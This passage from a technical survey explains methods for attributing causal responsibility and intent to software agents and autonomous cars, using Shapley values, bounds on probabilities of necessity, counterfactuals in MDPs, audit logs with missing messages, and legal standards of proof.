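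A second environment gave a more doubtful result. A language model acted as planner and told two other agents which objects to collect and where to take them. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one of these agents pick up the wrong object, and the planner changed its instructions in response. The planner's share of the effect was still zero, because the method sets each agent's later actions directly and so credits the move to the new destination entirely to the agent that carried the object. Measuring how orders influence the agents that follow them would need a different calculation.

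### Outcomes for which no individual is responsible

A responsibility void occurs when a group could have avoided an outcome but no individual member is responsible for it. For example, in a 7–4 vote, any two of the seven majority voters could have reversed the result by switching their votes, but none of them could have done so alone.

The Shapley value fills such voids automatically. In *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, the shares add up to 1 whenever all the agents together could have avoided the outcome, so each of the seven voters has a causal share of 1/7. This stops a group from escaping responsibility just by being large. But the individual shares are calculated from the fact that two voters together could have reversed the result, and they don't identify anything that a voter could have changed alone.

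In the earlier example, an assassin poisons a man's coffee only because the bodyguard has already added an antidote. The man survives, and neither of them could have changed that alone, so neither is individually responsible for his survival. Together they could have killed him by leaving out the antidote and adding the poison. The formula gives each a share of 1/2, which is a strange result because the assassin gets as much responsibility for the man's survival as the bodyguard does.

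Dividing responsibility does not remove every void. Suppose the person locked in the room with the keypad enters the wrong code on the only attempt. The right code would have opened the door, so the person has a causal share of 1 for staying locked in. But nobody had a strategy that was sure to open it, so all the strategic shares are zero. Whether this counts as a void depends on whether "avoidable" means avoidable with luck or with the knowledge available at the time.

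### Fair division and causal findings

The axioms make a division fair relative to v, but they do not ensure that v describes the causes correctly. Suppose v(J) is 1 when J contains an agent whose action was an actual cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, and 0 otherwise. Billy then adds nothing to any coalition, so the shares for the bottle are 1 for Suzy and 0 for Billy. This division satisfies the same axioms as the equal one, and choosing between them requires deciding whether Billy's action was a cause, which the Shapley value cannot settle.

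Equal shares can also come from very different situations. Suppose two players each choose a side of a coin and lose because they choose different sides. Either could have prevented the loss by choosing the other side, and each has a causal share of 1/2. Suzy and Billy have the same shares, although neither could have saved the bottle alone. Chockler and Halpern's measure distinguishes the two cases by giving 1 to someone who could have prevented the outcome alone and 1/2 to someone who also needed another person to act differently. The Shapley value loses this distinction because the shares must add up to the same total in both cases.

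For this reason, *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* uses its shares only to compare players within one model and one course of events. Baier and colleagues likewise note that a responsibility value may have no meaning beyond ranking events by causal relevance. An insurer dividing a bill needs shares that add up to the total, and the Shapley value is a reasonable way to get them. But the four crash probabilities at the icy junction (0.12, 0.20, 0.60 and 1) show more about what each driver could have changed than the two shares calculated from them.

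## Bounds when the causal model or the record is incomplete

Most of the calculations so far assume that the investigator knows the causal model and has a complete trace. In practice, investigators often know only how frequently each action leads to the outcome, and their logs may have gaps. They can still calculate the lowest and highest answers that fit the evidence.

Suppose a car can swerve left or right around a pedestrian, and it hits them half the time either way. On one occasion it swerves left and hits the pedestrian. At least two causal models could explain these frequencies. In the first, the road is icy half the time, and neither swerve avoids the pedestrian on ice. In the second, the pedestrian jumps left or right at the last moment, and the car hits them if it swerves the same way.

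| Model | Noise (probability 0.5 each) | Swerve left | Swerve right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice | road is icy | hit | hit |
| Ice | road is dry | clear | clear |
| Jump | pedestrian jumps left | hit | clear |
| Jump | pedestrian jumps right | clear | hit |

Swerving right would have helped with probability 0 under the ice model, because the road must have been icy, and with probability 1 under the jump model, because the pedestrian must have jumped left. A mixture of the two models can give any probability in between. More data on collision rates would not show which model is right, even from an experiment that randomized the swerves, because both models predict the same rates and no run shows the result of both swerves. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the available data cannot determine it. Other evidence, such as a patch of ice on the road or a video of the pedestrian,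 might still settle the question.

Even a complete MDP does not determine what would have happened under a different action. In an example from Oberst and Sontag, one action leads to states 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20, and an alternative action leads to them with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. One way to model the noise is to give each state an interval as long as its probability, lay the intervals end to end, and draw one random number between 0 and 1 that selects the next state under either action. The intervals can be in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 3, and both orders reproduce the MDP exactly. In either order, if the first action led to state 2, the number was between 0.25 and 0.50. The alternative action would then certainly have led to state 3 under the first order and to state 4 under the second.

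### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that an action passes the but-for test, given that the action and the outcome both happened. *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper from 2000 (Tian and Pearl, 2013), derives the narrowest bounds on PN that frequency data can support.

The simplest case has no confounding, which means that nothing influences both the agent's choice and the outcome. Let p be the rate of the outcome with the action and q the rate without it. Let b be the share of cases in which the outcome would happen either way. Among the cases where the agent acts and the outcome follows, the action was necessary in all except these, so

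PN = (p − b) / p.

The data do not reveal b, but they limit it. It cannot be larger than p or q, and it cannot be smaller than p + q − 1, because the two groups of cases must overlap by at least that much. This gives

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p.

| Rate with the action (p) | Rate without it (q) | Lowest PN | Highest PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 1 |
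| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

In the last two rows, the action raises the rate by the same 0.1, but the conclusions differ. When the rate goes from 0.8 to 0.9, the outcome would usually have happened anyway, so the action was probably not necessary. When it goes from 0.2 to 0.3, the action may have been necessary in anywhere from a third of the cases to all of them.

The rate of 0.6 is for the late braker, and the rate of 0.2 is for a car that always brakes. The threshold equation used earlier gave a probability of necessity of 2/3 for coasting, the lowest value these rates allow.

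Courts have often required the action to at least double the risk. More than doubling the risk is enough to meet the standard "more probable than not", because the lower bound on PN is above 0.5 when p is more than twice q. But it isn't necessary, since PN may still be above 0.5 when p is less than twice q, as in the row with 0.3 and 0.2. Tian and Pearl therefore call the courts' practice conservative.

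The range shrinks to a single value if the action never prevents the outcome, an assumption known as monotonicity or "no prevention". Everyone who would suffer the outcome without the action would then also suffer it with the action, so b equals q and PN equals its lower bound when there is no confounding. We can refute this assumption from frequencies if forcing everyone to act lowers the overall rate of the outcome or forbidding the action raises it, but we cannot confirm it from frequencies. Rates of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, are compatible with the action preventing the outcome in no cases or in as many as 20% of them.

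Confounding changes the calculation. In a hypothetical lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a man died after choosing to take a drug. In a randomized experiment, 1.6% of the patients who took the drug died, compared with 1.4% of those who did not. Among patients who chose for themselves, half took the drug, and 0.2% of them died, compared with 2.8% of those who did not take it.

The experiment shows that 1.4% of all patients would die if nobody took the drug. Half the patients chose not to take it, and 2.8% of them died, which already accounts for the full 1.4%. So none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it, and the probability of necessity for this man is 1. If we had used only the experiment and assumed that the drug never prevents a death, we would have got (1.6 − 1.4)/1.6, or 0.125. Tian and Pearl contrived these numbers, and real data will rarely give such a definite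 answer. But investigators of software agents can often collect both kinds of data, from ordinary logs and from reruns in which they force the action.

Covariates, which are other recorded facts about each case, can also narrow the range, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose that half of all runs take place on ice, and that either swerve hits the pedestrian 90% of the time on ice and 10% of the time on dry road. The overall collision rates are still 0.5 and 0.5, which by themselves allow any PN from 0 to 1. But in at least 80% of the runs on ice, both swerves would hit the pedestrian. So the other swerve could have prevented at most a fifth of all collisions, and at most a ninth of those on ice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) similarly tightens the bounds using partial knowledge of which variables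 affect which.

These bounds don't fix the weaknesses of the but-for test. If Billy always throws his rock, the bottle always breaks, with or without Suzy's throw, so the bounds give her throw a probability of necessity (PN) of exactly 0. Tian and Pearl acknowledge that PN is too crude for scenarios with several stages, where the process between cause and effect matters.

### Choosing one causal model for a trace

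Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming one particular causal model. The most popular choice for MDPs is the Gumbel-max model, which Oberst and Sontag introduced for this purpose. At each step, it draws a random number gⱼ for every possible next state j from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution. The next state is the one with the highest value of

log P(s, a, j) + gⱼ.

These draws reproduce the MDP's probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, a program keeps only the draws that lead to the logged transition and applies them to the alternative action.

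Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it satisfies counterfactual stability. Suppose the agent's action led to state i. Under another action, the result can change to state j only if that action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than it does the probability of i. In their four-state example, the alternative leaves the probability of state 2 unchanged, lowers that of state 3 from 0.30 to 0.25, and raises that of state 4 from 0.20 to 0.50. Stability therefore allows a change from state 2 to state 4 but not to state 3, which rules out the first order of the intervals.

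Stability is a substantive claim about how the world works. In the swerving example, the probability of a hit is the same for both swerves, so stability implies that swerving right would also have hit the pedestrian. This rules out the jump model. Stability is plausible when bad luck affects every action in the same way, as ice does, but it is a poor assumption when whatever makes one action fail would have made the other succeed. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot test such assumptions, because any two causal models that reproduce the same MDP fit the data equally well.

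A wrong MDP can mislead investigators too. In a simulation of patients with sepsis, Oberst and Sontag estimated an MDP from 1,000 patient records but hid the patients' glucose levels and whether they had diabetes. They then used this MDP to find a new treatment policy. Standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had produced the records, although it was much worse. The Gumbel-max model was equally optimistic overall, and it implied that in about 10% of the records, the patient died but would most likely have lived under the new policy. A closer look at one of these patients showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. Oberst and Sontag propose using the counterfactuals to find cases for experts to review, and this example supports that use much better than it supports using them to decide who was at fault.

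### Bounds over every causal model

Lally and colleagues instead compute the lowest and highest answers over all causal models that fit the MDP. They treat each value of the noise as a list that gives the next state for every combination of state and action. A causal model then assigns a probability to each list. In principle, a program can search over all such assignments, but there are far too many lists. Three states and two actions give 3⁶ = 729 lists, and ten states and four actions give 10⁴⁰.

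In their 2025 paper, they prove that simple formulas give the same answer as this search. Let o be the ordinary probability of the transition in the log, and r the ordinary probability of the transition we are asking about. With no further assumptions, the counterfactual probability lies between

max(0, (r − (1 − o)) / o) and min(1, r / o).

The exception is a question about the logged state and action, where the recorded result must recur. If the logged transition was certain, o is 1 and both bounds equal r, because we learn nothing about the noise from an event that was bound to happen. The rarer the logged transition, the wider the bounds can be. With two actions and two outcomes, these are Tian and Pearl's bounds. More generally, they match the bounds that Ang Li and Judea Pearl derived in *Probabilities of Causation with Nonbinary Treatment and Effect* (2022).

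We can apply the formulas to the late braker's collision. As in the earlier calculation, braking early as well would have slowed the car with probability 0.8, and otherwise the collision would have happened as before. Only the result of a slow approach depends on the causal model. The ordinary probability of a hit after a slow approach is r = 0.1, and the logged hit had probability o = 0.6, so the counterfactual probability of a hit after a slow approach lies between 0 and 1/6.

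The probability of a hit after early braking lies between 0.2 and 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/6 = 1/3, so the probability of necessity for coasting is between 0.67 and 0.80. The upper bound was 1 when we used only the overall collision rates, and knowing the intermediate states lowers it to 0.80.

To narrow the bounds further, Lally and colleagues assume stability and a second condition, counterfactual monotonicity. Despite its name, this is different from "no prevention". It has two parts:

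- If a state was reached in the log, that can't make it less likely than usual under another state and action.
- If a state could have been reached in the log but wasn't, that can't make it more likely than usual.

Lally and colleagues argue for their condition with an example in which state 0 leads to states 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the log shows a move to state 1. From state 1, the system ordinarily moves to state 0 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.6. They ask where the system would have moved if it had started in state 1 instead. Without assumptions, the bounds on the probability of each move are 0 and 1. The Gumbel-max model gives 0.35 for state 0 and 0.65 for state 2. Lally and colleagues object that the log contains no evidence favouring state 2 over state 0, since the two were equally likely and neither occurred. Adding their condition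 gives the ordinary values of 0.4 and 0.6.

For the late braker, the two assumptions raise the lowest counterfactual probability of a hit at low speed from 0 to 0.1. The PN for coasting then lies between 0.67 and 0.72. The threshold equation gives the lower value, and a model in which the slow approach has its own noise variable gives the upper one.

Lally and colleagues apply stability only to the transition in the log. If stability also had to hold for runs that end in *clear*, it would rule out any noise that causes a hit at low speed but not at high speed, and only the threshold equation's answer of 0.67 would remain. An investigator who reports that a result "assumes stability" should say which version they used.

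The second assumption is no easier to test than the first. It also excludes the jump model, in which a hit after swerving left means that swerving right would have been safe. Lally and colleagues say that investigators can drop the assumptions if an expert finds them unsuitable, and they give formulas for keeping only stability and for dropping both assumptions.

The experiments show how much the assumptions narrow the bounds on average. GridWorld and Frozen Lake are simple navigation tasks, and the GridWorld setting p controls how predictable movement is.

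| Environment | No assumptions | Stability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridWorld (p = 0.9) | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.082 |
| GridWorld (p = 0.4) | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.552 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.353 | 0.307 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0.138 |
| Aircraft control | 0.190 | 0.190 | 0.180 |

Together, the assumptions reduce the average width of the bounds by 1% to 18%, which Lally and colleagues take as a sign that they are not too restrictive. An investigator who distrusts the assumptions can therefore often drop them without widening the bounds much. However, the averages may understate the assumptions' effect, because they leave out transitions whose upper bound is zero, and stability works by setting some bounds to zero. The predictability of the environment affects the width much more. When movement in GridWorld is unpredictable, the average width is over half the range from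 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds over several steps.

Lally and colleagues also used the bounds to find policies that would have done well in hindsight. For each of 100 random runs, they looked for the policy with the best result under the least favourable causal model, and compared it with the policy that looked best under the Gumbel-max model. In the sepsis task, the worst-case value averaged 1,660 for their policies and −85 for the Gumbel-max policies. Their policies were bound to score higher because they were chosen to maximise this value, but the size of the gap shows how badly a conclusion based on one convenient causal model can fail if another model is true.

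### When the probabilities are estimates

The 2025 bounds require exact transition probabilities, but investigators usually have to estimate these from a limited number of runs. In 2026, Lally and colleagues extended the method to MDPs in which each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit. They first compute a confidence interval for every transition probability, then find the lowest and highest counterfactual probability over all MDPs within these intervals and all causal models that fit each MDP. If the transition intervals together contain the true MDP with at least 90% confidence, the counterfactual bounds also hold with at least 90% confidence.

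Suppose the probabilities for the late braker are estimates with these invented intervals:

- Early braking slows the car: 0.75 to 0.85.
- Braking when fast ends in a hit: 0.55 to 0.65.
- Braking when slow ends in a hit: 0.07 to 0.13.

Without the extra assumptions, the highest counterfactual probability of a hit at low speed is 0.13/0.55, or about 0.24, and the lowest is still 0. The total probability of a hit after early braking then lies between 0.15 and 0.43 (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.24), and the range for the PN of coasting widens from 0.67–0.80 to 0.57–0.85.

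More data can remove only part of this uncertainty. In GridWorld with p = 0.9, Lally and colleagues used runs by a worse policy to estimate how well an optimal policy would have done. The optimal policy's true value was 333.

| Data used to estimate the MDP | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 runs | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| 100,000 runs | 228 | 392 | 164 |
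| 1,000,000 runs | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| exact probabilities | 249 | 387 | 138 |

With a million runs, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from not knowing the causal model, so an investigator would learn more by studying the mechanism than by collecting more runs.

The 2026 paper also looks for the fewest logged actions that would have to change to guarantee a good enough expected result under every model in the set. This resembles the search for a smallest but-for cause, except that the result has to improve on average and under all the models. In one GridWorld run, the agent walked into a fire. With one action changed, it would have avoided the fire in most of the alternative runs but reached the goal in none of them. With two changed, it would have reached the goal in over 60%. The size of the cause therefore depends on whether we ask why the agent burned or why it failed to reach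 the goal. The Gumbel-max model often underestimated the number of changes needed. In an investigation, that would mean presenting a remedy as sufficient when it might not have been.

### Missing fields and missing messages

All these methods assume a complete trace. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show in *Auditable Agents* that a single missing field can make a question unanswerable. Suppose a rule requires approval before an agent sends an email, but the log has no field for approvals. Nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, no matter how many events it contains. The paper treats "undecidable" as a third result besides "complied" and "violated".

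Investigators can sometimes recover part of an incomplete record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that gives each language-model agent a hidden statistical pattern in its choice of words, so that its text is recognisable without a label. In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned between 82% and 87% of the text to the right agent. In a harder test, with all identity labels removed, agent-level attribution was only 21% to 25%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. Developers have to set the method up before anything goes wrong, and it doesn't show whether the text an agent wrote affected the outcome.

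*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) presents a system that calculates responsibility from an incomplete log, designed for groups of AI agents and robots that send each other commands. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on, and states what effect the message should have. A cryptographic seal makes later changes to the log detectable. If a message disappears, references to it usually remain, so the investigator knows that something is missing.

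After an accident, the system works in four steps:

1. **Production gate.** It keeps a command as a candidate only if the command's intended effect occurred and contributed to the outcome through an unbroken chain. Billy's throw would fail here, because his rock never hit the bottle.
2. **Grade.** It looks for causes under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. A cause X with witness W gets the grade 1 / (|X| + |W|), where |X| and |W| are the numbers of variables in each. An agent's responsibility is the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages. If either of two commands was enough, each agent gets 1/2. A required message that nobody sent, such as an order to halt, counts as a variable too.
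3. **Replay.** It reruns the events without the proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set amount.
4. **Duty.** It finds an agent culpable only if the agent both breached a registered duty and was a cause.

The first and third steps could conflict. If the replay removed Suzy's throw but let Billy's rock continue, the bottle would break anyway and her throw would fail the test. So the replay has to leave out Billy's throw or hold fixed the fact that his rock didn't hit the bottle.

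When the log may be missing messages, the system considers every completion consistent with the surviving evidence, treating each possibly missing message as either sent or not sent. It calculates an agent's responsibility in each completion and reports the lowest and highest values. Suppose either of two commands could have started a machine that injured someone, and only one of them is in the log. The agent who sent the logged command has a responsibility of 1/2 if the other command was also sent and 1 if it wasn't, so the system reports the interval from 1/2 to 1.

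Some gaps in the record make no difference. If the machine starts only when it receives both commands, and it did start, the command missing from the record must have been sent. The recorded command was then necessary in the only possible completion, so the interval shrinks to 1. An interval from 1/2 to 1 doesn't imply that 3/4 is the most likely value, since the method assigns no probabilities to the completions. Whether such an interval justifies a finding against the agent depends on thresholds that someone has to set separately.

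### Audita's assumptions and guarantees

The system relies on three assumptions:

- **Exact replay.** Investigators can rerun every component and get the same behaviour. With commercially hosted language models this is usually impossible, and repeated reruns give only statistical support.
- **A recorded channel.** Agents influence each other only through recorded messages. In a test that moved 31% of the coordination outside the record, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, but the system did not blame anyone too much.
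- **Secure keys.** Nobody steals an agent's signing key, so a signed message really comes from that agent.

Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove that the system never finds an agent culpable whose own recorded conduct complied with its duties, even if other agents act maliciously, though it may still report that the agent was causally involved. Deleting evidence can only make the result less certain. It can't raise the lower end of the interval for an agent whose messages all pass verification, and it can't give a culprit a clean acquittal. In 450 tests with deleted records, the interval always contained the true value.

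They also prove that if an agent can follow all its duties and still cause harm through an honest mistake, no standard based only on the record can both clear every agent that followed its duties and catch every agent whose wrong output caused harm. To catch them all, the auditor would have to know the right answer to the original task.

### Comparison with language-model judges

Du and Chen first tested the system on a team of language models that solved school mathematics problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers produced answers, an aggregator combined them and a verifier checked the result. The error is the sum of the differences between each agent's reported and true responsibility.

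| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita with access to the correct answers | 0.170 |
| Audita without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 failures, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so a judge that named only one of them could not have been fully right. But the "true" responsibility in this test is a Chockler–Halpern degree adjusted for duties, which is what Audita computes. The comparison therefore favours Audita over methods that define responsibility differently. Without duties, Audita did no better than changing one step at a time. With the smallest of the three language models tested, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita (an error of 0.041 against 0.111). The main judge was Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, and much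 stronger models are now available.

In 300 simulated robot-facility accidents in which nobody was at fault, Audita assigned no blame. The language-model judges named a culprit every time, although their instructions offered "NONE" as an answer. In another 74 incidents, a machine struck a worker because an agent had failed to order a halt. Audita identified the omission each time. When the list of candidates omitted that agent, the judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs.

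"Nobody at fault" here means nobody breached a registered duty. When Du and Chen changed the duties but kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. A narrow list of duties can therefore make culpable agents count as innocent, and this will not show up in the causal calculation. The system also needs to be able to rerun events. On fixed logs such as those in the Who&When benchmark, it performs about as well as a language-model judge.

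Even with replay, the calculation becomes slow for large incidents. It took about one second with eight interacting commands and about a minute with fourteen.

An investigator may have to vary both the causal model and the missing parts of the trace, but Audita varies only the missing messages, and Lally and colleagues vary only the causal model. Suppose the late braker's log is missing the first action and shows only that the car was far away, arrived fast, braked and hit the pedestrian. If the car coasted, the probability that coasting was necessary for the collision lies between 0.67 and 0.80. But the car may instead have braked early and slid on the ice, in which case coasting played no part and the probability is 0. The combined range is therefore 0 to 0.80. If the investigator can get the car's policy, which is to coast when far away, they can infer that it coasted, and the range returns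 to 0.67 to 0.80.

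## Thresholds and the verdict of insufficient evidence

The probability that coasting was necessary lies between 0 and 0.80. Before an investigator can draw a conclusion from that interval, someone has to decide how high a number must be to count against the agent, how low it must be to count in the agent's favour, and what to say in between. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose a rule for questions of intention that uses two quantities. The scope of agency σ measures how much the agent's choices could change the probability of the outcome. The intention quotient ρ runs from 0 for the safest available policy to 1 for the most harmful.

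The investigator first chooses a minimum scope and two cut-offs for the quotient. A trace then gets one of three verdicts:

- **Evidence of intentional behaviour**, if the scope reaches the minimum and the quotient is at or above the upper cut-off.
- **Evidence of non-intentional behaviour**, if the scope reaches the minimum and the quotient is at or below the lower cut-off.
- **Not enough evidence**, in all other cases.

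An agent may get a verdict of insufficient evidence because it had too little control. On sheet ice, a car trying to avoid a pedestrian hits one about as often as a car trying to hit one, so a collision is weak evidence of what the car was trying to do. An agent with plenty of control can also get this verdict if its quotient lies between the two cut-offs. Testing more scenarios often helps when control was low, because the same agent may have more control in a similar situation. It may not help when the quotient is middling, since a car that ignores pedestrians will have a middling quotient in most situations.

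### Generating similar scenarios

If the recorded trace gives no verdict, the method adds traces that resemble it. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe three ways to produce them:

- **Ask an expert.** The expert poses questions such as "What if the pedestrian had been visible earlier?", and the investigator translates each one into a trace.
- **Vary some of the state variables.** A program keeps the sequence of events, such as the positions and speeds, and changes surroundings that stay constant during a run, such as how slippery the road is. The investigator decides which variables may change and by how much. (The 2023 paper calls these variables "integral", and the later thesis calls them "peripheral".)
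- **Use a distance between states.** The program accepts any trace that stays within a set distance of the recorded one at every step. One can compute such a distance from the MDP's transition probabilities, but this is slow, and it is hard to explain to anyone why two states count as close.

The program adds a fixed number of traces at a time and averages the scope and the quotient over the whole set, including the original trace. It stops when the averages give a verdict or the set reaches a size limit.

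### The traffic study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried this on their crosswalk model of about 120,000 states. They set the minimum scope at 0.5 and the cut-offs for the quotient at 0.25 and 0.75, which Cano Córdoba calls "reasonable arbitrary choices" in his thesis. The recorded trace, in which the car hits the pedestrian, had a scope of 0.18, far too low for a verdict, and a quotient of 0.73, just short of the upper cut-off.

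The program then varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how readily the pedestrian stepped in front of the car, and whether the truck blocked the view. It added five traces at a time. These are averages over five repetitions:

| Traces in the set | Quotient | Scope | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
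| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 traces, the verdict was evidence of intentional behaviour. The quotient had passed its cut-off after the first batch, so the other 15 traces were needed only to raise the scope.

A comparison of three cars used the same recorded trace:

| The car's design | Traces | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the end of the street and hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | intentional |
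| Ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| Drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | non-intentional |

The second car reached the limit of 100 traces, and its quotient seemed to have settled at about 0.53.

The verdicts match the designs, but the test was easy. Cano Córdoba built the cars and the trace by hand to illustrate the method, and none of the cars was close to a cut-off after the extra scenarios. He suggests a study in which people judge the agents' intentions, which would show whether the quotient agrees with people's perceptions. A test on many agents trained for known purposes would show more directly how often the verdicts are right.

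The scope does not depend on how a car drives, so it differed between the cars only because the program had drawn different scenarios. Measured across 100 scenarios, the scope was 0.64. If the minimum had been 0.7 instead of 0.5, the program would probably have reached no verdict on any of the three cars.

The definition of the outcome also needs checking. The formula in both the paper and the thesis counts a collision when the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the road *or* across it. Taken literally, this means that a car passing a pedestrian on the pavement has hit them. The intended word is presumably "and", but every probability in the analysis depends on which word the program used.

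### Where the trace begins and ends

The earlier three-state example has a scope of 0.50 and a quotient of 0.87. Under the cut-offs from the traffic study, this is just enough for evidence of intentional behaviour. Small changes in the record can reverse that verdict even if the agent behaves in exactly the same way:

| Record | Scope | Quotient | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three states | 0.50 | 0.87 | intentional |
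| Without the first state | 0.35 | 0.86 | not enough evidence |
| With a final skid logged as two more states | 0.30 | 0.87 | not enough evidence |
| Without the last state | 0.70 | 0.86 | intentional |

The agent has no control during the skid, so the two extra states lower the average scope to 1.50/5 and leave the quotient unchanged.

This gives manufacturers a way to avoid unwelcome verdicts. A recorder that starts late, or takes more frequent readings once the wheels lock, lowers the average scope without recording anything false. An investigator can correct for the extra readings by leaving out states with a scope below, say, 0.05, which restores the average of 0.50. But the investigator can't recover a missing first state, where the agent had most control, and should then report that the record is incomplete, not that the agent had little control.

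### When to stop and which scenarios to use

Stopping as soon as the average reaches a cut-off makes a positive verdict more likely than it should be. Suppose the cut-off is 0.75 and a car's quotient averages 0.70 over all relevant scenarios, so the verdict should stay undecided. Each batch gives either 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, and the scope is always high enough. An investigator who checks after every batch has a 50% chance of a positive verdict after the first. The average also reaches 0.75 if the first batch gives 0.6 and the next three give 0.8, which raises the chance of a positive verdict by the fourth batch to 56%. If the investigator decides in advance to check only once, after 20 batches, the chance is about 2%.

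In the traffic study, the hostile car's average quotient was above 0.75 at every check, so early stopping does not explain the verdict on it. Early stopping can affect the verdict when an agent is close to a cut-off, so in those cases the investigator should set the number of scenarios beforehand.

Both automatic methods of generating scenarios accept only traces that end in the outcome. A policy in the small car model shows how this can distort the result. The car brakes while *far*, brakes again if it arrives *slow*, but coasts if it arrives *fast*. If the final state is left out, its quotient is 0.07 on runs where it arrives slow and 0.36 on runs where it arrives fast. Since braking works 80% of the time, the average over all its runs is 0.13, which is below the lower cut-off of 0.25. But fast arrivals account for 69% of its collisions, so the average over runs that end in a collision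 is 0.27, which is above the cut-off.

Another problem is that Cano Córdoba and colleagues do not sample the agent's own runs. A generated trace only has to be possible under some sequence of actions, even one the agent would never take, so a cautious car may be judged in states it would almost never enter. The cautious car in the traffic study still had a quotient of only 0.14, but an agent trained with machine learning may behave erratically in states its policy normally avoids.

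They also suggest favouring scenarios with a high scope. These reveal the most about the agent's aims, but including them weakens the minimum scope as a safeguard. Adding one scenario with a scope of 0.82 to the recorded trace, which had 0.18, would raise the average to 0.50. They do not say whether the average quotient gives more weight to traces with a higher scope, which can change the result. If one trace has a scope of 0.9 and a quotient of 0.2, and another has a scope of 0.1 and a quotient of 1, the average quotient is 0.60 unweighted and 0.28 weighted by scope.

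As the program adds scenarios, its verdict depends less on the recorded collision and more on the car's general behavior. The recorded collision was one of the 21 traces behind the verdict on the hostile car, so it had a weight of less than 5%. The other 20 show that the car tends to hit pedestrians when it can, but they do not show that its actions caused this collision, in which it had little control. The evidence about its tendencies is a good reason to take it off the road, but a finding about this accident should rest on the recorded trace. A report should therefore give both sets of figures.

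### A threshold of one half

Civil courts usually have a single cut-off. The claimant must show that a fact is more likely than not. *Standards of Proof in Civil Litigation* quotes Lord Denning's explanation that equal probabilities are not enough, so a probability of exactly 0.5 fails. A speech on the UK Supreme Court's website quotes a judge who in 1974 put the standard at odds of "at least 51 to 49". A probability of 0.505 would pass Lord Denning's test but fail the 1974 one.

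Judges are often wary of such precision. Lady Hale has called percentages "positively unhelpful". In a judgment quoted by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2022), Mr Justice Mostyn considered whether a mother had deliberately turned off an oxygen supply. He found "on the barest balance of probability" that it had been turned off at all, and admitted serious concerns that he might be wrong.

Two findings can each pass the threshold while the claim that combines them fails it. Suppose the probability that the supply was off is 0.55 and, if it was, the probability that the mother did it deliberately is 0.8. Each step is more likely than not, but the probability of the whole claim is 0.44. The same problem can arise when an investigator first finds that a car caused a collision and then that the car intended it. The threshold should therefore apply to the combined claim.

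A court must find a disputed fact either true or false. In the 2008 House of Lords case *In re B (Children)*, Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system whose only values are 0 and 1: "There is no room for a finding that it might have happened." If the court remains in doubt, the party with the burden of proof loses.

An investigator with an interval instead of a single probability can compare the whole interval with one half. The earlier calculations include all three possible results for the probability of necessity:

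| Case | Interval | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The late braker's coasting, with a complete log | 0.67 to 0.80 | above one half |
| An action that raises the rate of the outcome from 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.11 to 0.22 | below one half |
| The late braker with its first action missing from the log | 0 to 0.80 | on both sides |

In each of the first two rows, every causal model that fits the evidence gives the same answer. In the third row, the answer depends on what the missing record contained. A court would decide against whoever had the burden of proof. An investigator can instead report that the car's policy would settle the matter.

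This comparison makes sense only for probabilities, but Audita's intervals contain degrees of responsibility. A value of 1/2 can mean that either of two commands was certainly enough, not that there is a 50% chance the agent was responsible.

### Compensation for a lost chance

With a single cut-off, a claimant with a probability of 0.51 receives full compensation and one with 0.49 receives nothing. This can be hard to accept, as in the House of Lords case *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), which Black recounts in *Ghost of a chance*. A doctor negligently told Malcolm Gregg that a cancerous lump was harmless, which delayed his treatment by nine months. His chance of surviving for ten years without the disease fell from 42% to 25%. The trial judge dismissed the claim because a better outcome had never been more likely than not, and Gregg lost his final appeal by three votes to two.

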